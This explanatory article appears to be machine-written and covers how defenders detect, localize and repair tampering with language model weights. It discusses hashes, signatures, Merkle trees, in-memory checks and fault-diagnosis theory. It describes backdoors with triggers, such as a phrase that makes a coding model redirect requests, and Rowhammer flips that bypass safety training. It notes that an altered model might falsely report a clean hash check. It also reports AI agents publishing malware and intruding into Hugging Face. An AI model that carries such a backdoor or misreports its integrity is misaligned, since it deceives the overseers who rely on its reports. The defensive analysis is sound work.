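# Can a model detect and localize unauthorized changes to its own weights?

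## Weights, tampering, and what detecting or localizing a change means

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training sets the model's weights, the millions or billions of stored numbers that determine these predictions. Anyone who can change the weights can change what the model does. Developers routinely take a model that someone else trained, train it further for their own purposes and pass it on. The same access also allows changes that the model's owner did not ask for and may not notice. Researchers have tried several ways of finding such changes afterwards. One possible way is to use the model itself, which can answer questions about its own behavior and, with the right tools, read the file that holds its weights.

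### Weights and activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how layers pass information to one another through the residual stream, a running vector at each text position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the earlier layers added. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

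A network's activations are the values it computes on the way to an answer, including the contents of the residual stream. They last for one run, so a vector that an experimenter adds to the residual stream is gone when the run ends. The weights, including any changes made to them, carry over from one prompt to the next. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between a prompt, whose effect ends with the task, and an edit to the weights, which stays and requires no extra computation per answer.

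A change to the weights can be hard to detect because a running model does not read its weights as data. The weights affect it only through the activations they produce, and a change that matters for one rare kind of input may barely alter the activations on other inputs. The shared stream also makes a change harder to localize. Elhage and colleagues note that information a layer adds to the stream persists unless another layer actively deletes it. The activations in layer 20 can therefore look wrong because of a damaged matrix in layer 5.

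### Kinds of change

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. In a full fine-tune, all the weights in the layers can change. A LoRA adapter leaves the stored weights unchanged but alters the effect of some of them by adding the product of two small matrices. The product has low rank, meaning it can act along only a few independent directions.

A direct edit writes new values into chosen weights without any training, and it can be tiny. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) describes a backdoor in a single neuron that takes up 6,144 of a model's 1.24 billion weights, about five in a million. Across the edits in that study, scores on text-generation benchmarks moved by at most 1.7 percentage points, which is within normal noise. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) reports a successful edit of a Qwen model that altered 0.02 percent of its weights.

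Random corruption simulates unintentional damage, such as a memory fault. Fan and colleagues produced it by overwriting eight rows of one MLP matrix with noise 200 times as large as the usual spread of the matrix's entries. The damaged model solved almost none of its test problems.

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only under a particular condition, called its trigger. The term refers to the behavior, whether it was planted by full fine-tuning, an adapter or a direct edit. The trigger may be a rare string of characters, but *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) also lists broader conditions, such as the topic of the prompt or a mention of events after the model's training data ends. The behavior may be a fixed reply, a topic worked into otherwise normal answers, or compliance with requests the model would usually refuse.

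Suppose a company pays a contractor to fine-tune a coding model to write better web requests, but some of the training examples are poisoned. When a prompt contains the sentence "This is for the Beech trial.", the finished model writes code that replaces the .test ending of the user's host name with .invalid, which sends the request to a different host. Without the sentence, the code is correct. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, built models of this kind from Gemma 3 270M, a small open model with 18 layers and 268 million weights, using host names that nobody can register. In a real coding assistant, such a redirect could leak data. Ordinary testing would miss it unless a tester happened to type the sentence, but the weights that produce the redirect are always in the model file.

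### Four tasks

Detection means deciding whether a change was made. Localization means identifying which part of the model changed, at a stated level of detail such as a layer, a matrix or a single neuron. Characterization means describing what the change makes the model do. Repair means removing that effect while keeping the rest of the model working.

Suppose the company still has the original model. A file check, such as comparing hashes, immediately shows that the delivered weights differ, but not where they differ. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the difference, but after a full fine-tune, that difference spans every layer. In Bulut's models, training could change 100 million weights, and the changes from the few lessons about the Beech trial are mixed with those from everything the contractor was supposed to teach. Saying that the change is in all 18 layers would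 be correct but useless. The company wants to know which part of the difference produces the redirect, and subtraction alone cannot show that.

If the attacker plants the same redirect by editing one neuron, subtraction finds that neuron exactly. But the list of altered values doesn't show that the edit involves hosts or trials, and testing the model on a thousand ordinary coding tasks may turn up nothing odd. Characterization can also be partial, since a backdoor has both an effect and a condition that triggers it. Bulut's method, which translates the weight difference into a page of affected tokens, can show that the model now favors "invalid" where "test" belongs, but not which phrase triggers the change.

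Even a full description of the change does not guarantee that the company can repair it. The company could train the model to ignore the Beech sentence and still not know whether a paraphrase would trigger the redirect. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a multi-year US intelligence research program on hidden backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call complete removal an unsolved problem, even after a backdoor has been discovered. Removal attempts reduce the threat, but they usually degrade normal performance and leave the defender unsure whether the model is clean. Reinstalling the original model would certainly remove the redirect, but it would also discard the training the company paid for.

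A later task doesn't always depend on the earlier ones, though. Comparing the old and new models' outputs on ordinary tasks can reveal the preference for "invalid" without showing which matrix changed, so the change is characterized but not localized. A repair can also work without restoring the original weights. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, the investigating model wrote its own values into the corrupted rows, and the repaired model regained 83 percent of the original's accuracy on image tasks.

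### What makes a change unauthorized

The weight difference alone can't show whether a change was authorized. If the company were moving its services to new addresses and had asked the contractor for a model that redirects requests, exactly the same difference could be the work it ordered. Bulut builds this into the task by giving the reviewer a brief, a few sentences on what the update is supposed to change. One brief forbids any change of host, another allows a move to .invalid, and a third allows a move to .example. The same model complies with the second brief but violates the other two.

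A detector therefore finds a change or a behavior, and we need a record of what somebody permitted to tell whether it is tampering. Some behaviors, such as sending a customer's passwords to a stranger, are wrong whatever the brief says. A detector that looks for them relies on a standing rule that nobody may permit them, which is itself a very general record. It will miss any unauthorized change that looks harmless.

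The weights are an unreliable guide to anyone's intentions in other ways as well. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, by rotating all the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behavior the same. Almost every stored value would still change. Permitted training can also have results that nobody requested. *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for tampering with safety training, notes that even benign fine-tuning can destabilize a model's safeguards. Reese and colleagues also describe "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a model picks up by learning a false shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these much like planted ones, even though nobody tampered with the model to create them.

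Evaluating a detector raises the same difficulty. A method that compares a backdoored model with its original may detect the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor. To separate the two, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger near the top of its list for some of the backdoored models, but it ranked the trigger just as high for the control. The method had detected that the model was trained on prompts containing the trigger, which is a weaker result than detecting a backdoor.

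### Who investigates

The changed model is in the weakest position to detect the change because the suspect weights also produce its report. A fault can corrupt that report along with the model's other outputs, and an attacker could in principle train the model to deny the change. A model so badly damaged that it can no longer solve a math problem is also unlikely to diagnose the damage.

A healthy copy, with the same design and training as the suspect model but without the alteration, avoids this problem. Fan and colleagues used such a copy in their repair experiment, although they describe it as a model repairing "a damaged copy of itself". The undamaged model did the reasoning, but it read weights and ran tests only on the damaged one. Its only information about the damage was that some values were corrupt. It could not read its own intact weights, which would have let it find the changes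 by subtracting one set of weights from the other. A different model of equal ability might do as well with the same tools, so it remains an open question whether using a copy of the same model helps.

An outside monitor can be a person, a script or another language model, and what it can achieve depends heavily on whether it has the original model. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume that the monitor has the original but does not know the trigger or the hidden behavior and has not seen the poisoned data. Comparing two related models to find out what changed is called model diffing. Bulut's monitor can also fine-tune the original on clean data several dozen times to learn what a normal weight difference looks like. A buyer who receives a finished model from a third party may have only that one file. The buyer then has to judge whether the model looks altered without an original to compare it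 with, and a badly trained model can look like a sabotaged one.

### Error rates and rare events

The true positive rate of a detector is the share of altered models that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of unchanged or harmlessly changed models that it flags. Both rates depend on the threshold for raising an alarm. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a random altered model above a random unaltered one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

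None of these figures gives the probability that a flagged model has been tampered with, which also depends on how common tampering is. Suppose a detector has a true positive rate of 85 percent and a false positive rate of 2 percent, and 1 model in 1,000 has been tampered with. The detector's rates are close to those Bulut measured for the redirect (85 and 2.2 percent, with an AUROC of 0.968). Among 100,000 models, the results would be as follows:

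| | Tampered with | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 85 | 1,998 | 2,083 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 97,902 | 97,917 |
| All models | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,083 flagged models, 85 are real cases, or about 4 percent. With prevalence p, true positive rate t and false positive rate f, the share of flags that are real is pt / [pt + (1 − p)f]. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) applies this formula to human auditors who flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged pieces of work and 17 of 49 honest ones. If 1 percent of all work were sabotaged, only 1.6 percent of their flags would be correct.

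In 2000, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* made this argument for computer security, showing that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for a detector when attacks are rare. In the example above, raising the true positive rate from 85 to 100 percent increases the share of correct flags only to about 5 percent, while cutting the false positive rate from 2 to 0.1 percent increases it to 46 percent. Even at the original rates, a flag raises the odds of tampering about fortyfold, which is a reason to investigate further but poor grounds for accusing a contractor.

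The figure of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and the true figure is unknown. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, found five malicious models. The main campaign had hidden its malware at the end of the model file, after the weights, so the count is little evidence of how common altered weights are, and such a scan could easily miss them. Backdoors are far more common in research test sets. About half of the 19,264 models that the US program built for its tests contained one, and at that prevalence 98 percent of the flags from the detector in the table would be correct.

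Bulut's false positive rate of 2.2 percent is an estimate based on 7 flags among 320 clean models. The data are compatible with a true rate of up to about 4 percent, which would halve the share of flags that are correct. A rate measured on one kind of model also may not hold for another. In the same study, a simple rule-based script flagged 26 of the 320 clean models, but on a larger model, with the same threshold, it flagged 17 of 27.

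A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two flags in a row from detectors with the rates in the table would then raise the probability of tampering from 4 percent to about 64 percent. But independent mistakes are hard to get. Bulut's reviewer wrongly flagged seven clean models, and it flagged five of them again when it read the same page under a different brief.

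## Checking weights against a trusted copy

A defender who has the original model, or even a short fingerprint of it, can check whether the stored weights have changed without running the model. The tools come from ordinary software security and detect a single flipped bit as well as they detect a full fine-tune.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make an altered file with the same hash. If a delivered model's hash matches the recorded one, the model can therefore be treated as identical to the original. The test also never flags an identical file, so it avoids the base-rate problem of statistical detectors.

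The recorded hash must be trustworthy, though. An attacker who can replace a model on a download page can also replace the hash listed beside it. A digital signature guards against this. The publisher computes the signature from the hash and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed that hash.

Google (2025) recommends signing models so that users can verify them at every step from training to use. OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, publishes a standard for this. The model's publisher lists every file in a release with its hash and signs the list once. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalog this way, and the security company HiddenLayer reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting the standard. Users still have to decide whose signature to accept. IBM's command for checking its Granite models specifies the IBM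 address that the signature must come from, because otherwise a valid signature from anyone would pass.

The list should cover more than the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and settings around a model, which publishers often leave unsigned. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would stop that attack, but few open model sites do this.

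### Finding the altered block

A single hash shows that a file changed, and a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, can show where. For example, a publisher could split a 1-gigabyte model file into 1,024 blocks of 1 megabyte and hash each block. The publisher then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives 512 new hashes, and repeats this until one hash is left at the top. The programming site Baeldung notes that the publisher can split the data in any way, as long as everyone who checks it splits it the same way. The whole tree contains 2,047 hashes, which take up about 64 kilobytes with SHA-256, so a defender can keep the tree without keeping the model.

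Suppose someone alters block 700. The defender builds the same tree from the delivered file and finds that the top hash is wrong. One level down, the hash for blocks 1–512 matches, but the hash for blocks 513–1,024 does not. At each further level, the defender compares only the two hashes below the one that failed. This narrows the mismatch to blocks 513–768, then 641–768, and so on until the tenth level identifies block 700. Below the top hash, the search takes 20 comparisons instead of 1,024, although the defender must still read the whole delivered file once to build the tree.

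If someone alters three blocks, the search follows up to three paths and takes at most 54 comparisons. According to the documentation of *hanfei_fa*, a library on docs.rs, finding k changed blocks among C takes on the order of k log C steps. Each block's hash depends only on the bytes in that block, so a change in block 37 can't hide or imitate a change in block 700. In the model's behavior, however, two changes can affect the same output, and one can conceal the other.

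Blocks are pieces of a file, and they correspond to parts of the model only if the publisher arranges them that way. *hanfei_fa* builds its tree from layers, then the matrices in each layer, then chunks of each matrix, so a failed hash can be traced to a specific matrix. But a 1-megabyte chunk still holds more than 500,000 16-bit weights. An edit to one neuron can also change many chunks, because the neuron's output weights may be scattered across a matrix. After a full fine-tune, nearly every block fails its hash check, so a hash tree is no better than subtraction at isolating the Beech redirect.

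### Weights already in memory

Weights can change in memory after their file passes its check. Checking the file again won't detect this, because the copy on disk stays intact. Radiation and aging hardware can flip bits in memory. Attackers can also flip bits deliberately with Rowhammer, which accesses neighboring rows of memory many times in quick succession. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks that bypass a language model's safety training by flipping as few as 5 to 25 bits.

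One remedy is to hash the weights in memory. *BridgeHammer* (2026), which uses Rowhammer to plant backdoors in image-recognition networks, also tests a program that computes a SHA-256 hash of the loaded weights just before the network runs and stops if the hash is wrong. This took 2.42 milliseconds for a 262-kilobyte network and 206 milliseconds for a 24.3-megabyte one. The time grows in proportion to size, so a 100-gigabyte language model would take more than ten minutes at that speed. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, also put the time for such a model at several minutes on an ordinary processor. That is far too slow to repeat before every answer, and an attacker can alter the weights between the check and their use. Spoczynski and Melara propose hashing on the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model, which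 they expect to take seconds.

Error-correcting memory checks continuously but gives a weaker guarantee. On the workstation GPUs studied in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), it appears to store one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. It corrects one flipped bit in such a group and detects two, but three can lead it to "correct" the data to a wrong value without an alarm. Several changes can therefore mask one another, unlike altered blocks in a hash tree. With error correction off, Lin and colleagues produced 387 double flips and 2 triple flips across four GPU models. With it on, as NVIDIA had recommended as the main defense, they still crashed one of these GPU models about once an hour and showed that an attacker could gain administrator-level access.

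A stronger error-correcting code can catch more changes. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, hide check bits in the least important bits of the weights, so the check needs no extra memory. Their hardware checker design detects every single-bit flip and adds 0.41 percent to the chip's area. An attacker who knows how a code groups the weights can concentrate flips in one group until correction fails, so SANAI uses a secret key to assign weights to groups. In a test with 500 deliberately chosen flips, ordinary grouping left 9 to 49 groups uncorrectable, while keyed grouping left none in five of six settings. The method protects only the most sensitive layers, and it was tested under the assumption that the layers holding the check bits stay undamaged.

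Tahmasivand and colleagues test the computation instead of the stored bits. Their program, LM-Fix, runs a fixed input through the model and compares the final layer's output with a stored reference, value by value. It detects more than 94 percent of random single-bit flips and nearly all multi-bit flips. With a 200-token test input, it slows the model by about 1 to 7.7 percent. After a mismatch, it compares each layer's output with that layer's reference, then finds the affected rows and columns of the matrix, which also makes repair possible. The model only does its usual arithmetic and ordinary code makes the comparison, although *LM-Fix* describes the model as playing an active role in detecting its own faults. The detection rates are for random flips. An attacker could choose a change that has no effect on the test input, which the comparison would miss.

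All these checks rely on the machine that performs them. Hardware attestation is meant to reduce that reliance. A processor measures the software and data it has loaded and signs the result with a key built into the chip, so someone elsewhere can verify it. Spoczynski and Melara use an Intel technology that isolates and attests virtual machines, but extending that protection to the GPU depends on a later version. In 2025 they still listed hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as future features of their system.

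### What a matching hash leaves open

A hash does not show what a change does, and a signature proves only who signed. If the contractor plants the Beech redirect and then signs the finished model, the signature is valid and every block matches the contractor's list. The same happens if an attacker poisons the training data before an honest contractor signs, because a hash check can only detect changes made after the publisher computed the hash. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) examines how poisoned datasets and model files can lead coding assistants to run malicious commands.

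Legitimate updates also change the hash, so each one needs a new signature. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that hashing 10,000 model variants of 50 gigabytes each would take 50 to 100 hours on an ordinary processor. An adapter may also arrive as a separate file and leave the base model's hash unchanged, so the publisher has to sign the combination. Signed records show who changed a model and when. *Atlas* (2025) proposes keeping them for every step in a model's history, in a log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. An individual draft that Sharif submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force covers the signing of training data, weights, deployments and single outputs.

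Many users run a quantized copy of a model instead of the file that the developer signed. A quantized copy stores the weights with fewer bits and usually comes from a third party. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such copies and found that none recorded enough of the inputs for an outsider to recreate the files. In a trial with four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai recreated one of eight files from the published description alone. After they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and the precision used for each matrix, they recreated seven of the eight exactly.

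Without an exact match, a verifier has to decide whether a difference is tampering or harmless rounding. Liu and Tsai found that scattered tampering with up to about 0.2 percent of the weights can pass as normal variation, and that a targeted edit can evade their statistical test. The 0.2 percent limit is about ten times the size of the edit in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*. Even recreating the weights exactly from the source model fails if that model is malicious. In *Mind the Gap*, researchers built models that appear harmless at full precision but misbehave after quantization, so an honest conversion would produce the harmful copy.

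Identical weights can also behave differently on different machines. In *Weight2Shell* (2026), the security company CertiK trained a model whose hidden behavior depends on small differences in how chips round numbers. The model stayed harmless on an NVIDIA GPU but ran a command on an Apple computer, even though its hash would be the same on both.

A model with access to a command line could run a hash check on its own weight file. The program would compute the correct hash whatever the weights contain, but an altered model might falsely report a match. The company can avoid this by having the program send its result directly to a person or another system, and it must also keep the reference hash where the model cannot change it. With those precautions the check is reliable, but the model no longer contributes to it.

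### Research attacks and real incidents

Researchers have repeatedly shown that they can attack a model by altering its weights. Examples include CertiK's model and the *BridgeHammer* backdoors. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reported in November 2026 that Microsoft researchers had planted a backdoor in a language model by modifying a handful of neurons. *GPUHammer* (2025), which Lin and colleagues credit with the first Rowhammer bit flips on an NVIDIA GPU, used them to reduce a model's accuracy. All of these were demonstrations on the researchers' own systems.

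The documented real attacks put the malicious part outside the weights. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) exposed a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and showed more than 200,000 downloads. Its loading script installed data-stealing software. In November an AI agent published a fake Llama model whose files contained a credential-stealing program instead of weights, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The five malicious models that Düzgün's scan found had 2,428 downloads. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) says the attack relied on the chat template, a small script that formats each prompt. In two of the models, the template made replies begin with a command that unpacked the hidden malware. A signature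 over the weights alone would not have covered these templates.

The Next Web (2026) reports that the security firm Protect AI scanned more than four million models and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them. That total covers every kind of issue, so it does not show how many models, if any, had altered weights.

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. The intrusion could have been more serious, because many people download their models from the site. OpenAI later disclosed that its own models were involved (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face reported that it found "no evidence of tampering" with public models (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the company's findings cover only the systems and logs it examined.

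None of these incidents is a confirmed case of someone covertly altering a production model's weights, and no such case appears to be publicly known as of early December 2026. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that it has never happened, because malware scans can miss such changes and a hash check reveals them only if someone recorded a trustworthy hash beforehand.

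## The theory of diagnosing several faults at once

A defender who can compare stored weights with a trusted copy can find three altered blocks almost as easily as one. The task is harder when the defender sees only the blocks' combined output. Engineers faced this problem in electronic circuits long before language models existed, and they worked out when they could tell several faults apart and when the evidence fit more than one explanation.

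### Conflicts and diagnoses

In *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (1987), de Kleer and Williams analyze a circuit with three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, and two adders, A1 and A2. Each multiplier receives a 2 and a 3, so each should give 6. A1 adds the results of M1 and M2 to produce the output F, and A2 adds the results of M2 and M3 to produce the output G. Both outputs should be 12, but the measured values are F = 10 and G = 12.

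F would be 12 if A1, M1 and M2 all worked. Since it is 10, at least one of them is faulty. A set of parts that cannot all be working is called a conflict, so {A1, M1, M2} is a conflict.

G also leads to a conflict, even though it has the expected value. Suppose A1 and M1 work. M1 then gives 6, and because F is 10, M2 must be giving 4. If M3 and A2 also work, G should be 4 + 6 = 10. But G is 12, so {A1, A2, M1, M3} is a conflict. M2 is not in this set because we inferred its output from F without assuming that it works.

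A diagnosis is a set of parts which, if assumed faulty, accounts for everything observed, so it must include at least one part from each conflict. A1 and M1 are each in both conflicts, so either one is a diagnosis by itself. M2 is only in {A1, M1, M2}, so a diagnosis that includes M2 also needs a part from {A1, A2, M1, M3}. Adding A1 or M1 would make M2 unnecessary, which leaves A2 and M3. The minimal diagnoses, those with no unnecessary parts, are {A1}, {M1}, {A2, M2} and {M2, M3}.

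*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) independently turned this reasoning into a general theorem. A hitting set shares at least one member with every set in a collection. Reiter proved that the minimal diagnoses of a system are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its conflicts. The theorem covers any system whose normal behavior an investigator can describe in a suitable logic. *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022), a taxonomy of diagnosis algorithms, still uses it.

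Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson showed in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis* that Reiter's published search procedure could miss some hitting sets. The procedure could drop one branch as a duplicate of another and later drop the other branch too, which lost a valid diagnosis. Their corrected version keeps the shared result.

Any diagnosis that adds faulty parts to a minimal one also fits the measurements, because a faulty part may still give the right result for some inputs. Five parts allow 32 combinations of working and faulty, and 27 of them remain possible after both measurements.

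### Masking

The diagnosis {M2, M3} requires two errors that cancel. If M2 gives 4 and M3 gives 8, then F is 6 + 4 = 10 and G is 4 + 8 = 12. M2 is 2 too low and M3 is 2 too high, so G looks normal although both parts that feed A2 are faulty. Masking is when one fault hides the visible effect of another. The diagnosis {A2, M2} works similarly, with M2 giving 4 and A2 giving a sum that is 2 too high.

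An investigator who assumes that there is only one fault will suspect only A1 and M1, because the faulty part must then be in every conflict. But if M2 and M3 are the faulty parts, both suspects are healthy. The mistake comes from using the normal value of G to rule out M2. De Kleer and Williams therefore do not treat a part as healthy just because an output matches its predicted value.

They also show how further measurements can correct such a mistake. In their example, M2's output is 2 too low and A2's is 2 too high, and each part has an independent 1 percent chance of failing. After F = 10, the diagnoses {A1}, {M1} and {M2} each have a probability of about 32 percent. After G = 12, {A1} and {M1} each have about 48 percent. The investigator then measures M1's output and finds the correct value, 6. This raises the probability of {A1} to 94 percent, although A1 works correctly. The next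 measurement finds that M2 gives 4, which proves that M2 is faulty. Measuring M3 and finding 6 then proves that A2 is faulty too.

The 94 percent comes from assuming that faults are independent, which makes any particular pair about 100 times less likely than a single fault. That assumption is reasonable for parts that wear out. An attacker who edits two matrices for one purpose does not choose them independently, so the same calculation would give false confidence.

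The theory also gives an investigator little reason to look for masked faults, which cancel each other out, when the output is correct. De Kleer and Williams consider a chain of four inverters, parts that turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. They rate each measurement on a scale where 0 is ideal and 1 means it provides no information. If the chain's output is wrong, measuring at the midpoint scores 0.31. If the output is right, the midpoint is still the best place to look for masked faults, but measuring there scores 0.999.

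### The number of possible diagnoses

Allowing for several faults greatly increases the number of combinations to consider. A system with 1,000 parts has 1,000 possible single faults, 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. With no limit on the number of faults, n parts can have up to 2ⁿ diagnoses, as de Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter (1990) point out in *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems*.

The number of tests need not grow as fast as the number of candidates. A yes-or-no test can at best halve the list of candidates, so 10 ideal tests could identify one fault among 1,000 parts, while identifying three would take at least 28. A hash tree comes close to halving the list with each test because its blocks don't affect one another's hashes. Where faults can mask one another, a test that divides the candidates so evenly may not exist.

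Knowing how parts fail can shorten the list of possible diagnoses. De Kleer and colleagues give the example of two inverters in a row. An input of 0 should produce a final output of 0, but the output is 1. If a faulty inverter can do anything, the first, the second or both may be faulty. Suppose instead that a faulty inverter either always outputs 0 or passes its input on unchanged. If the second inverter is faulty, it must be passing on a 1 from the first, because its output is 1. But the first inverter's input is 0, so its output of 1 is correct. The two inverters therefore cannot both be faulty. Altered weights have no such short list of failures, because an attacker can write any value.

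### When the tester may be faulty

The circuit had a reliable investigator, but Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, studied systems whose units test one another. A healthy unit always reports correctly whether the unit it tests is healthy or faulty, while a faulty unit may give either answer, whatever the truth.

Suppose at most t units are faulty. Preparata and colleagues proved that identifying all of them from one round of tests requires at least 2t + 1 units, and that at least t others must test each unit. To see why 2t units are too few, imagine that half of them are faulty. The healthy units report each other as healthy and the rest as faulty, and the faulty units may also report each other as healthy and the rest as faulty. The results would be the same if the two halves swapped places, so nobody can tell from them which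 half is healthy.

Adding one more unit breaks the tie, because at least t + 1 units are then healthy. If every unit tests every other, the healthy units all report each other as healthy. Any group whose members all report each other as healthy must be entirely healthy or entirely faulty, and since at most t units are faulty, a group of t + 1 must be healthy. Its members' test results then identify all the faulty units. Each unit needs at least t testers because, with fewer, all of its testers could be faulty, and their answers would reveal nothing about it.

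For one fault, the smallest such system is a ring of three, in which U1 tests U2, U2 tests U3 and U3 tests U1. The table shows some possible results and what an investigator would conclude from each, assuming at most one fault.

| Faulty units | U1's report on U2 | U2's report on U3 | U3's report on U1 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | Healthy | Healthy | Faulty | U1 is faulty |
| U1 | Faulty | Healthy | Faulty | U1 is faulty |
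| U1 and U2 | Healthy | Healthy | Faulty | U1 is faulty |
| U1 and U2 | Healthy | Faulty | Faulty | U3 is faulty |

If only U1 is faulty, the investigator always identifies it, whatever U1 reports. U2 correctly reports that U3 is healthy, and U3 correctly reports that U1 is faulty. U2 cannot be the only faulty unit, because a healthy U3 would not report U1 as faulty. U3 cannot be the only faulty unit either, because U2 would have reported it.

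With U1 and U2 both faulty, the results can be the same as for U1 alone, so the investigator misses U2. In the last row, the investigator blames U3, the only healthy unit, because the results match a single fault in U3. Every unit may also report the next one as faulty. No single fault explains that pattern, so the investigator at least learns that more than one unit is faulty.

Finding the faults one at a time takes fewer tests than finding them all at once. Preparata and colleagues show that in a ring of five units, each testing the next, two faults can produce the same test results as one. But if one or two units are faulty, the investigator can always identify at least one faulty unit from the results, replace it, and run the tests again. Each round takes five tests, whereas identifying both faults in a single round takes at least ten. Finding the faults one at a time still requires at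 least 2t + 1 units.

Another option is to detect some faults without locating them. *Diagnosis in a Network of Processors*, a survey of this field by Thulasiraman and Su, describes "safe" diagnosis, which locates up to t faulty units and also detects when a larger number are faulty, without locating them all.

A system needs at least three units to guarantee that it can identify even one faulty unit, and a unit that tests only itself is a system of one. The theory assumes that a healthy unit always reports itself as healthy, while a faulty unit may report either result, so only a report of "faulty" is conclusive. Asking a language model whether someone has altered its weights is a similar self-test, but an unaltered model may violate the theory's assumption by wrongly reporting a change.

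Adding a second model is not enough by itself, because if the two models report each other as altered, their answers do not show which is right. Running three copies of the suspect file doesn't help either, because all three contain the same alteration. The original model is useful because the defender has another reason to trust it, such as a matching hash. A tester known to be healthy can examine all the others directly, so the minimum of 2t + 1 no longer applies.

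The minimum applies to guarantees that must hold even when faulty units give the worst possible answers. *On diagnosability of large multiprocessor networks* (Ahlswede and Aydinian, 2007) lists the possibility of such answers among the model's basic conditions, along with a limit on the number of faults and the requirement that faults are permanent. In practice, an altered model might report its alteration honestly, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

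### Inferring changes from a model's outputs

A similar doubling appears when a defender tries to work out which weights changed from their effect on a model's outputs. Suppose that changing a weight shifts each output in proportion to the change and that the effects of different changes simply add up. Let δ be the list of changes, with one entry per weight and a zero for each unchanged weight. Let y be the list of resulting shifts in the measured outputs. Then

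y = Aδ,

where the matrix A has a row for each measurement and a column for each weight. A column shows how much each measured output shifts when its weight increases by 1. Columns are independent if the only way to combine them and get zero is to multiply all of them by zero.

Suppose at most k weights changed. The defender can detect every such change only if none of them produces y = 0, so every set of k columns must be linearly independent. Otherwise, some combination of k or fewer changes would cancel out.

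To localize the changes, the defender also needs each possible y to come from only one list of changes. If two different lists, δ and δ′, produce the same y, then A(δ − δ′) = 0. Each list has at most k nonzero entries, so their difference has at most 2k. Unique localization therefore requires every set of 2k columns of A to be linearly independent.

Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad state this condition in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (2009) using the spark of a matrix, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If an explanation has fewer than half that many changes, every other explanation has more changes than it does.

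Here is an example with three weights and two measurements:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Measurement 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Any two of the columns are independent, but the column for weight 3 is the sum of the other two, so the spark is 3. If only one weight changed, the defender can always tell which one. A result of (2, 0) then means that weight 1 increased by 2, and (2, 2) means that weight 3 increased by 2.

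If two weights may have changed, the defender can still detect the change but may be unable to localize it. The result (2, 2) could also mean that weights 1 and 2 each increased by 2. With three changes, even detection can fail. If weights 1 and 2 increase by 2 and weight 3 decreases by 2, the changes mask one another and both measurements stay the same.

*Decoding by Linear Programming* (Candes and Tao, 2004) shows that this ambiguity arises whenever a few columns are linearly dependent. Some combination of those columns adds up to zero, and moving some of them to the other side of the equation gives two different explanations for the same result.

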